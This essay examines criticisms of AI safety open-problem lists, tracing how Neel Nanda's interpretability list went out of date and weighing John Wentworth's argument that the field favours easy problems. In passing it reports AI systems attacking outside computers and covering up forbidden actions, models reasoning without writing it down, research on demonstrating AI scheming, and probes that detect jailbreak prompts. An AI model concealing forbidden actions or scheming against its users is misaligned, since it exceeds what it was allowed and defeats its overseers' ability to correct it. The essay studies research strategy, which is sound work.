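# Criticisms of open-problem lists in AI safety: going out of date, and favouring tractable problems over important ones

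## What open-problem lists are and why newcomers are given them

An open-problem list is a published collection of unsolved research questions or project ideas for others to take up. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have written dozens of them. Many are for newcomers who want to help but do not yet know what to work on.

Introductory courses in AI safety exist, but there is no settled syllabus for moving from them to original research. *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, sums up the usual advice as reading the books and posts, joining the discussion, and hoping to learn to think "by osmosis". The page mainly suggests a list of easy open problems, like those PhD advisers give students in their first or second year. It offers no solutions on mentorship.

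Mentors are scarce. MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for several months, accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Jobs are no easier to get. The forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital with more capacity?* describes organisations that lack the time to train juniors and so hire people who need almost no supervision. Many newcomers therefore have to find a first project without anyone to advise them.

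Student mathematics research gives an idea of how much help newcomers without a mentor are missing. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an account of a summer research programme for undergraduates in Duluth, calls problem selection "the biggest single decision in student research mentoring". The mentors there spend the preceding year searching new papers for suitable problems. For 2026, they also ran some of their selected papers through ChatGPT 5.4 Pro a month ahead to remove problems that an AI could easily solve. A newcomer to AI safety without a mentor has to find a suitable problem alone or take one from a list.

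### Importance, tractability and legibility

Arguments about lists depend on how important, tractable and legible a problem is. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. For example, a dependable way to tell when a powerful model is deceiving its operators would do a great deal of good. Tractability is how much progress one can expect from a given amount of work. Converting a published benchmark to run in Inspect, a software framework for testing models, is very tractable, since a competent programmer who puts in the hours will probably finish. A problem is legible if outsiders such as company leaders, policymakers and funders can easily see and understand it. Anyone can see what is wrong when a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. The question of what it would mean, mathematically, for a program to have a goal is less legible, though it may matter just as much.

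None of the three guarantees the others. If they always went together, it would make no difference which of them a list-maker selected for.

### Kinds of list

By October 2025 there were so many lists of open problems that somebody had compiled a list of them. It has about twenty collections of research projects, on subjects from AI governance to AIXI (a mathematical model of an ideal agent), plus others under headings such as community building. The compiler mostly left out anything from before 2024, so most of the twenty were less than two years old. *A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, 2020) had about thirty entries on AI when it was last updated in December 2022, nearly all of which would have been too old for the later list.

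Beginners' lists come with grades of difficulty and advice on how to start. Neel Nanda's 200 problems in interpretability, begun in 2022, are the best-known example. A more recent one is Marius Hobbhahn's *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* (2025), which covers tests of what AI models can do or are inclined to do. Many entries give a difficulty, a time estimate and the name of whoever suggested the idea. "Improve existing evals" is rated easy to medium and takes from two days to a month, while turning the vague commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks into tests is rated hard and may take several months. Hobbhahn had already described this kind of list in *Which evals resources would be good?*, with well-scoped problems for newcomers and less well-scoped ones for PhD students.

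Newcomers need not be beginners at everything. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, addresses working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, sorts the problems by mathematical field so that readers can turn straight to their own, and keeps the full set in an online repository that he invites readers to correct and extend. (Levine also wants AI to be "legible", but he means that researchers can understand how a system represents concepts internally, which is a different matter from the legibility of a problem.)

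Surveys by many experts tend to describe a whole subfield. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups. It reviews the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, by examining their internal parts, and calls for better methods, a clearer idea of how to apply those methods to particular goals, and attention to the social and technical questions around the work. The review presents these as problems the field "may benefit from prioritizing", not as advice on what a newcomer should work on first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more specific about who should act. It labels each problem with the reason it is open, such as a lack of consensus among experts, and with who ought to work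 on it, mostly developers' safety teams and specialists in risk management.

Lists for newcomers can also draw on surveys. Two of the interpretability problems that Levine offers to mathematicians are more precise versions of problems from a survey by Sharkey and colleagues.

Laboratories and funders also publish lists, from which outsiders can learn what work an employer or a grantmaker would like to see. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) responds to researchers who often ask its staff what they can work on today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. Its suggestions include measuring how aligned a model is, monitoring models in use, and making models forget dangerous knowledge. *Evals projects I'd like to see* (2025) accompanied a call for grant proposals from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One project on that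 list is a survey of top AI researchers on how much the best models speed up their work.

### The case for lists

People who make these lists most often argue that a list makes it easier to get started. In *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, Hobbhahn tells readers they can begin without asking permission, and some entries come close to step-by-step instructions. To improve an existing test, the newcomer picks a public benchmark, reads its questions closely, notes what is wrong with them, and writes a scoring guide from 1 to 10. A language model then scores every question by that guide. The newcomer checks some of the scores against their own intuition, revises until the two agree, and has the model write better questions. Hobbhahn also makes failure less of a deterrent. One project is to build a realistic demonstration of an AI system scheming, which means covertly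 pursuing aims its users would not approve of, and he says that even a post reporting three months of failed attempts would be useful evidence.

Levine also suggests a small first step for harder problems. His first problem concerns programs that can read each other's code, where each cooperates once it can prove that the other will. He asks how long such proofs have to be, which is a serious question in logic, but he suggests starting by tabulating the shortest proof length at which two particular programs cooperate.

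There was demand for such lists. In January 2023, someone asked *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI alignment?* One reply pointed to Nanda's list, saying that an experienced researcher had just begun to lay out specific problems with detailed guidance. The person replying admitted they had not yet looked at it closely.

Lists also let experts pass on ideas they have no time for. Anthropic says it would like to see progress on many of the directions it lists but lacks the capacity to invest in them itself. Hobbhahn asks contributors for follow-up questions from their finished projects, which he thinks "typically make for great projects". His announcement, *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*, credits more than twenty experts with contributions over four months, which is more experts than a newcomer could easily consult.

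The same announcement gives coordination as a purpose. People can mark what they are working on in a shared list, so that others can join them or choose a different problem. Hobbhahn's list names researchers who are already converting particular benchmarks, with a request to contact them first. Jay Bailey, another researcher, put Nanda's problems into a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, mainly so that people could scan and sort them, but also to help people avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. A list only helps with coordination while somebody keeps its entries current.

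The most important argument for giving newcomers a list is that it lets them borrow an expert's judgement until they have some of their own. Newcomers lack research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches will prove worthwhile. They may not even be able to tell which established researchers to believe; the page on Rice's wiki suggests that they cannot distinguish "crackpots from geniuses". How much a list helps depends on whether the expert has exercised judgement and whether readers can see it. In *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (June 2026), Austin Chen recalls the big lists of project ideas from the days of the Future Fund, a grantmaker that closed in 2022, and suggests that with large sums again entering the field "it might be time to bring back the lists". Chen's own sixteen are mostly organisations and events to set up, including a hiring service and a prize.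 They range from ideas Chen is very confident in to "completely harebrained" ones, and Chen declines to say which are which. That is a reasonable way to provoke an experienced founder, but it offers very little to a reader looking for someone else's judgement.

Some evidence suggests that few people use these lists. Aird's directory was for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so it covered animal welfare and nuclear war as well as AI. In December 2021, twenty months after posting it, Aird wrote that he knew of nobody who had definitely used it to choose a project and then finished that project. A commenter, EdoArad, reported that nobody had contacted him to take on a project from his own list, and that going through it in person with people who wanted a project had met with very limited success. He guessed that people find it hard to motivate themselves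 to work alone on someone else's problems. Aird shifted his efforts to mentorship and training programmes.

I would not be fair to the lists to rest much on this.

People rarely tell a list's author that they finished something from it, though one commenter said he occasionally returned to the directory of other lists when deciding what to research next. That directory gives a beginner far less concrete guidance than Hobbhahn's step-by-step entries.

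### How list-makers choose what to include

Most list-makers say that their lists are incomplete. Anthropic asked its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, then sorted the replies into categories. It calls the result "a tasting menu" and says that it is not comprehensive. *Evals projects I'd like to see* likewise offers a subset of personal favourites and says that there must be great ideas nobody has suggested to its author. Neither list ranks its entries by importance, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing problem is unimportant or just wasn't suggested.

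Other list-makers choose problems that a newcomer can manage. In *evhub's shortform*, evhub picked ideas from a longer backlog because they were small enough to fill a single post and needed little oversight. Even so, evhub thought it would be quite hard to do any of them well without talking to evhub first.

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) give the fullest statement of a selection rule, in the fifth post of a series on what they called pragmatic AI safety. They included only problems that researchers could study empirically with machine learning, and could work on without making AI systems more capable in general as a side effect. They said that alignment had further problems, many of which nobody had yet made concrete. The need to be legible to academics had also influenced the material, since many of the same areas came from a 2021 paper that Hendrycks and others wrote for an academic audience.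 Woodside and Hendrycks explain that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

Within those limits they were unusually careful. They rated each problem in dots for importance, for tractability and for neglectedness, meaning how few people were working on it, gave brief reasons, and printed criticisms of the problem whether or not they agreed with them. These are their four entries under alignment:

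| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | One of the criticisms they printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making models averse to gaining power | ••• | ••• | •• | No military would want it without international coordination |
| Making models honest | ••• | ••• | •• | Studies goad models into lying in contrived situations |
| Making models decide morally | ••• | ••• | •• | Researchers weak in ethics may do poor but influential work |
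| Automating moral philosophy research | ••• | ••• | • | Moral philosophy makes no progress |

All four have the same marks for importance and neglectedness, so anyone using the dots to choose among them would be choosing by tractability. They would drop the automation of moral philosophy, which, according to the post, no one was working on. The ratings also don't cover problems that the selection rule kept off the list.

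Critics of open-problem lists make two main complaints. The first is that entries go out of date, often within months, as researchers solve or overtake them or come to think them less worthwhile, while newcomers keep working from the list. The second is that lists steer newcomers towards problems on which progress is easy and away from problems that somebody needs to solve. This is called streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. In 2024, John Wentworth said that the field as a whole had this habit of choosing easy problems.

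## What happened to Nanda's list of 200 problems

Neel Nanda, who has since led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, began publishing his list on 28 December 2022. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field who wanted an idea of where to start. He argued that interpretability was young and full of easy discoveries, and that a beginner could make some of them by studying a very small model or one that someone else had trained. The problems fall into nine categories, each with its own post. In each post, Nanda explains why the area interests him, warns of common mistakes and recommends reading before he lists the problems.

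He also graded the problems for difficulty. Problems graded A were good for beginners, and he guessed they would take someone who had learnt the basics between a few days and two weeks. B problems were within a beginner's reach but would take at least several weeks. C problems were harder or vaguer and could easily fill a two- or three-month internship, so he did not recommend them to anyone just starting. D problems were exciting, ambitious ideas that someone would first have to turn into a project. Some problems have a range, such as B–C, often because they have an easy version and a hard one.

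Nanda called the grades very rough guesses, especially the times, and said he had starred the most exciting problems purely by personal taste. He had concentrated on concrete problems where he thought progress would be easiest, and told readers that many less concrete ones could also have a large impact. In one category, the beginner trains a small network on a task like addition and works out how it gets the answer. Nanda said these problems were easier and very good practice, but also less useful. The caveats in his introduction did not cover how long the problems would stay worth working on.

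### The notice of July 2024

Parts of the list went out of date quickly. Several problems refer to Neuroscope, a website Nanda built to show which text most strongly activates each neuron in a model. OpenAI released a similar tool in 2023, and Nanda soon told an audience that it was better than his and that they should probably use it instead.

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a notice at the top of the list, writing that it was "fairly out of date" and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example, he said it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which he thought were by then among the more interesting areas. He described the list as two years old, although it was not yet nineteen months old. He hoped to find time for a second version one day. He later helped write the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, but a survey of a whole field does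 not help a beginner in the same way.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of interpretability projects in mid-2024 for much the same reason. Its team said that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but was now over a year and a half old, so that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. The first and longest part of Apollo's list is mostly about sparse autoencoders and the closely related transcoders.

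### Sparse autoencoders rise and fall

Sparse autoencoders address an old difficulty in working out what a language model's neurons do. A model contains many neurons, each of which produces a number in response to the text. Researchers had hoped to learn what a model was doing by finding out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores them in overlapping patterns. To separate these patterns, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activity from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are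 active at once. They hope each feature will then stand for one thing that a person can recognise.

In 2024 much of the field was moving toward work on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals that year were scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Nanda's correction to his list therefore fairly described the research frontier when he wrote it.

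It lasted about eight months. In March 2025 the same team, with Nanda among the authors, reported that it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful, even if the request used a jailbreak, meaning text designed to get round the model's refusals. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

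The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's raw activity as input. It performed almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the prompts it was trained on. A detector with about twenty features could, and it worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity than on the activity itself, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information the task needed.

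The autoencoders' one success was helping the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, found that simpler methods could spot this kind of flaw about as well.

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from the harmful-prompt test. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not beat an ordinary probe on this test. If so, the result is evidence against interpretability in general, at least for tasks like this one, and tells us little about sparse autoencoders in particular. Nanda replied that the test was only one reason he had changed his mind. He said that several other attempts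 at practical tasks had failed, the tool had shown a series of technical faults, and its few successes seemed niche or contrived.

I think Nanda's reasons justify moving a team's effort, which is all that Smith and colleagues did. They thought the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but said the tool was not useless and some people should keep working on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still include new work on sparse autoencoders and describe them as a valuable tool. Smith and colleagues' advice about which projects to do is more relevant to a newcomer using Apollo's list. They wanted much less work on small improvements to the trade-off between how few features an autoencoder uses and how well it rebuilds the model's activity, and more on why it fails at practical tasks. Several of Apollo's suggestions, such as better penalties for using too many features,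 are close to the work they wanted less of.

By mid-2025 Nanda had also stopped hoping that interpretability would completely reverse-engineer AI models, and saw it as one useful method among many. That December, he and his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards working directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI goes well. Most of the problems on his 2022 list involve reverse-engineering.

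### Single neurons come back

The list opens with eight questions about single neurons in small language models. One is how far a researcher can get in working out everything a neuron does in a one-layer model. These questions would have had little point if superposition had made single neurons meaningless, and sparse autoencoders seemed to offer an alternative to studying neurons one at a time.

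In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that explanations built from neurons could be as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addressed the main objections to this approach. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, also looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

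One of their examples is a neuron in a Llama model that fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

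Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came to a similar view using a different model. When they switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also traced how the model tells apart the meanings of a neuron that has more than one, a problem very close to one on Nanda's list.

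Other researchers dispute how far this goes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models of different sizes. For each word or part of a word, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Practical uses are also still modest. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

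So Nanda's questions about single neurons are relevant again, but I would not give them to a beginner unchanged. He put them in a category about language models of one to four layers, which are much smaller than real ones and so easier to study. The 2026 work uses models with billions of parameters, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run many of their experiments.

### Four ways for an entry to age

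Staleness covers several different things, and they call for different responses from a reader.

Some of the problems on Nanda's list have been solved. He asked how a language model adds two-digit numbers and, in a separate problem, how a small network trained to add does so with five-digit numbers. For both problems, the public sheet that tracks the list now links to an explanation from October 2023, less than ten months after he began publishing the list.

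A new method can make a problem less worth solving before anyone has solved it. One of Nanda's most ambitious entries, which appears in a second public tracker, proposes to take a trained model, make one of its layers ten times wider by copying every neuron ten times, add some noise and train it further, to see whether the overlapping concepts separate. The tracker still records no answer, but fewer people now have a reason to want one, because sparse autoencoders gave researchers a way to attempt the separation without rebuilding the model.

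The same entry also rests on a premise that researchers have begun to doubt. Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons in InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. He blames flaws in the model's design and weak tools. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. If his hypothesis also holds for language models, several of Nanda's problems are about getting rid of superposition when it was never the main obstacle.

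Lastly, researchers can come to think that an unsolved problem matters less for safety, even though nothing is wrong with its premise. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Nanda's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to concentrate on understanding models fully by breaking them into parts, and now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Among the reasons, which Nanda could not have allowed for in 2022, are real cases of AI systems attacking outside computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and signs that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

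Of the four ways a problem can go out of date, only being solved is more or less permanent. The other three depend on what researchers currently believe, and the return to neurons shows how quickly those beliefs can reverse.

### Which problems people took up

Jay Bailey's tracking sheet for the list, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, gives some idea of how people used the problems. It has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem or would like to. In September 2025, the first 98 problems in the sheet covered three of the nine categories and the start of a fourth.

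| Nanda's grade | Problems | With work or interest recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| B, or a range such as A–B or B–C | 64 | 15 | 23% |
| C or harder | 21 | 2 | 10% |

This steep fall is what one would expect if newcomers take the easiest problems first, but it is weaker evidence for any broader claim. Grade A was meant for beginners, who were the people most likely to use the sheet. More people will also try a grade A problem because it takes days, while a grade C problem takes months. Experienced researchers working on a hard question, such as how models memorise phone numbers, had little reason to report their work in a spreadsheet for newcomers.

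The entries are also voluntary. In *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, Bailey asked readers to comment with any work they knew of, so work that nobody mentioned is missing. An entry doesn't mean that anyone finished, either. Of the 28 problems with entries, 19 link to some work, ranging from research papers to a student's final project that its author believed was a partial solution. The other nine show only that somebody had signed up.

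Harder problems are not necessarily more important. Sorting a list of numbers is graded A and probably matters very little, but several of the neglected C problems are narrow follow-ups to a single paper and may not matter much more. The eight opening questions about single neurons, mostly graded around B, had no recorded work or sign-ups, but they came back into favour a year later.

At least five sign-ups date from after Nanda's notice, the last of them from May 2025. In April 2025 somebody signed up for the addition and subtraction of five-digit numbers, in the same row as the link to the 2023 explanation of addition, though they may have wanted to work on subtraction. Nanda's notice that he had stopped recommending the list was on his post but not in the introduction to the sheet, so anyone who went straight to the sheet could have missed it. Five people in ten months is not many, but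 we don't know how many others started on a problem without signing up.

### Keeping a list current

The easiest remedy is to date the list. Nanda warned later readers in a notice of only a few sentences, but the notice covers the whole list at once, so a reader cannot tell which problems he would still have recommended. A date and a short verdict on each entry would be more useful but would take far more time, and Nanda had not found time for a second version.

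Bailey's sheet spreads the work of updating the list by letting readers report progress. Readers are also asked to date their sign-ups so that others can tell how recent each one is, but not everyone did. The column for finished work can record that a problem has been solved or attempted, but not that a better method has arrived or that the field has lost interest.

An expiry date on each entry would deal with that. Readers would know to stop relying on an entry after that date unless the list-maker had renewed it. If the list-maker was too busy to do so, the list would be plainly out of date, which is better than looking current. In interpretability, a year seems about right, given that Nanda's correction lasted eight months. The drawback is that good problems would lapse along with bad ones. The questions about single neurons, for example, would have expired long before anyone went back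 to them.

Authors and readers keep revising some lists after publication. When Hobbhahn and his contributors announced their list of evaluation projects in *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*, they left it open to comments and invited further contributions. Mathematicians have been doing this for much longer. Demaine, Mitchell and O'Rourke (2001) began *The Open Problems Project* with thirty problems in computational geometry, and the collection grew to over 75. The editors no longer encourage new problems, but they still ask for updates to the old ones, especially full or partial solutions.

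Keeping a list up to date is easier in geometry than in AI safety. A proof settles whether a geometry problem is still open, and anyone who knows of the proof can send in the update. Whether an interpretability problem is still worth three months of a newcomer's time is a matter of judgement, so somebody with good judgement has to keep reviewing the list.

One reply is that beginners can still learn from an out-of-date problem. Students in the established sciences often spend years learning to use their tools on toy problems that no serious researcher would take up. Nanda made a similar point when he published the list, writing that a project that flopped but left the beginner with skills and experience was "still a big win". The reply is a good one for solved problems, because beginners without a mentor can check their work against the published solution. It is less convincing where a new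 method has taken over, because the beginner may spend weeks getting good at tools that few people still use. It also doesn't help somebody who chose the problem because they thought the answer was needed, since they could have learnt the same skills on a problem whose answer somebody still wanted.

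## The argument that the field works where progress is easy

On the tracking sheet for Nanda's list, people were most likely to take up the easiest problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published on 26 December 2024, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours mathematical theory, argued that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists similarly work where progress is easy, which he called streetlighting. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.) He argued that they therefore neglect the bottleneck problems that somebody has to solve before advanced AI can be safe.

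Wentworth assumed this rather than trying to prove it. He linked to earlier posts criticising particular lines of research, and said that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He wanted to explain how the field got this way and what to do about it. He did not discuss open-problem lists, so applying his argument to them is an inference.

### Why easy problems win

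Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Alice learns why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has a few small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

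Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck problem. But funders can easily see Bob's results, and can hardly measure whether they make humanity safer. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it will be like Bob.

In this model, the field would fill up with people like Bob whether or not the easy problems were the right ones, so a newcomer can infer little about a research topic's importance from its popularity. This could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. The model doesn't show that Bob's work is worthless, and Wentworth notes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

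He thinks AI companies choose between theories in much the same way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and consults two safety thinkers. One thinker's view of the risks rules out racing, while the other's might permit it if read loosely. The company adopts the second view because it is more convenient, and an even more convenient version spreads among its staff.

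Newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them, which selection does not explain. Wentworth explains it with the example of Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could tell that anything was wrong, so she could not rely on the sensors to test a solution or to train the AI. She briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors, which Wentworth says is the first time she has thought about the real problem. But she sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

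The researcher justifies working on the easier problem only after choosing it. She may say that a simpler version will still be useful, or that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier problem helps, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very often added an assumption that made the level easier, then claimed that the level was impossible without it. But research problems, unlike puzzle levels, may have no solution. Simplifying a research problem is often a sensible way to begin, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether someone was doing that or avoiding the difficulty. Wentworth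 also expects that someone who loses one rationalisation will promptly find another, which makes his account very hard to refute.

One commenter doubted that the flinch was common, since researchers gain status by pointing out new difficulties. Another, who had met between 100 and 200 AI safety people in about two years, said the vast majority were doing tractable, legible or comfortable work. The second account supports Wentworth's claim about what people work on, but not his explanation of why.

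### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see a way to start on the hard problems. He thinks they need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though he does not insist on the degree and has no doctorate himself. He later explained that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can notice when a problem resembles another one and use the tools that worked there. He would like these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and gives ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an early example.

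He blames the situation mainly on student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he thinks bring in fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. Figures from MATS do not fit this well. Only about 20% of participants in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were typically working professionals. In its latest round, student groups ranked behind five other main sources of applicants, including personal recommendations and posts on X.

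Nobody has tested the remedy either. Wentworth relies on his own experience of physicists, and one commenter asked whether they make headway or "just stare at the sheer cliff for longer". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, shared some of Wentworth's concerns but called his dismissal of mainstream research unfair and uninformed. He feared it would antagonise people and make it harder to advocate for theoretical work.

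### What a list could change

Alice's hard problem came from a published document that set it out for others to work on. *Nobody's on the Ball on AGI Alignment* credits the idea to Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team. A list could therefore send newcomers towards very hard published problems like Alice's, but lists for beginners usually send them towards easier ones.

An invented example illustrates how much harm this could do if Wentworth's selection model is right. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and all of them go through two rounds of funding. In each round, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones continue. That leaves 2 people on hard problems (50 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 32 on easy ones (50 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table compares this with what might happen if somebody published a list of easy problems.

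| | Start on hard problems | Start on easy problems | Left on hard problems | Left on easy problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 50 | 50 | 2 | 32 | 94% |
| The list moves 30 people from hard to easy problems | 20 | 80 | about 1 | 51 | 98% |
| The list attracts 30 extra people, all to easy problems | 50 | 80 | 2 | 51 | 96% |
| The list moves 30 people, but 40% of those on hard problems continue each round | 20 | 80 | 3 | 51 | 94% |

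A list that moves 30 people barely changes the share working on easy problems, which was already 94%, but it cuts the number working on hard problems from 2 to an average of 0.8. If only a handful of people ever work on a bottleneck problem, that is a serious loss, and anyone who looked only at the overall balance of the field would miss it.

Whether the list causes any loss depends on what its readers would have done without it. If they would have worked on nothing, the list adds people to easy problems without taking anyone away from hard ones. The share of people working on easy problems still rises, to 96%, so a rising share is not by itself evidence of harm.

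Funding matters more than the list in this example. Raising the share of people on hard problems who can continue each round from 20% to 40% would keep more of them on those problems than removing the list would. The percentages are made up, but in general a list affects people once, when they choose a problem, while funders affect them every time they apply for money. Someone who accepts Wentworth's model should therefore worry more about grants that require results within months than about lists.

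### The comparison with capabilities research

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, agreed that most work on aligning today's kinds of model was probably streetlighting, but he did not think this meant the whole field had gone astray. He compared alignment with capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. By his estimate, at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing towards human-level AI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast. Critics used to say that neural networks only matched surface patterns and revealed nothing about real intelligence. They were partly right about the early networks, but work on those networks still led to progress.

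Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the most popular work is poor too. Gao answered that this had also been true of capabilities research. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably language models improve as they get bigger.

Gao's comparison shows that a field can succeed while most of its members work on the wrong things. But alignment researchers may have more trouble finding out which work was right. Capabilities researchers could build a larger model and see that it performed better. An alignment method that works on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, and by then it could be too late to try another.

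Wentworth largely agreed with Gao about interpretability. He thought 90% of interpretability research was poor, but that the pressures on it did not seem too bad. He said the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. His harshest criticism was therefore of areas outside Nanda's list. Gao suggested four that might be useful, including debate and deliberately creating misbehaving models to study. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, though he thought frightening demonstrations might have some political value.

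### Hard problems and feedback

Other critics replied that theoretical work on hard problems, such as developing a mathematical theory of ideal agents, can go wrong for years without the researcher finding out, while someone who trains a model and measures what it does will often discover a mistake quickly. *Nobody's on the Ball on AGI Alignment* makes a similar case against Christiano's later, more mathematical research, arguing that progress in deep learning has nearly always come from experiments and crude tricks, so progress in alignment probably will too.

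Theorists also disagree about which problems are the core ones. One commenter pointed out that published lists of core problems all differ, and that Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Most researchers must therefore be wrong about at least some of the core problems, and those who persist may spend years on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that misplaced persistence had historically been as large a problem as streetlighting. Disagreement among theorists also makes it hard to write a list of bottleneck problems as an alternative to a list of easy ones. Such a list would reflect one school's view, and newcomers would be poorly placed to judge it.

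Wentworth has a test that doesn't depend on quick results. He asks whether a piece of work is general enough to remain relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem, when much else will have changed unpredictably. This is a sensible question, but answering it takes judgement about the future, so it can't replace an experiment. People with Wentworth's outlook and people with Gao's can apply the test to the same project and reach opposite answers.

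### Importance times tractability

LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published his post, invites users to review each year's posts about a year later. Thomas Kwa gave Wentworth's post −4 points, calling it unhelpful on balance and wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people at MATS. He argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, but accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, the organisers' summary, lists Kwa's review among the more interesting ones.

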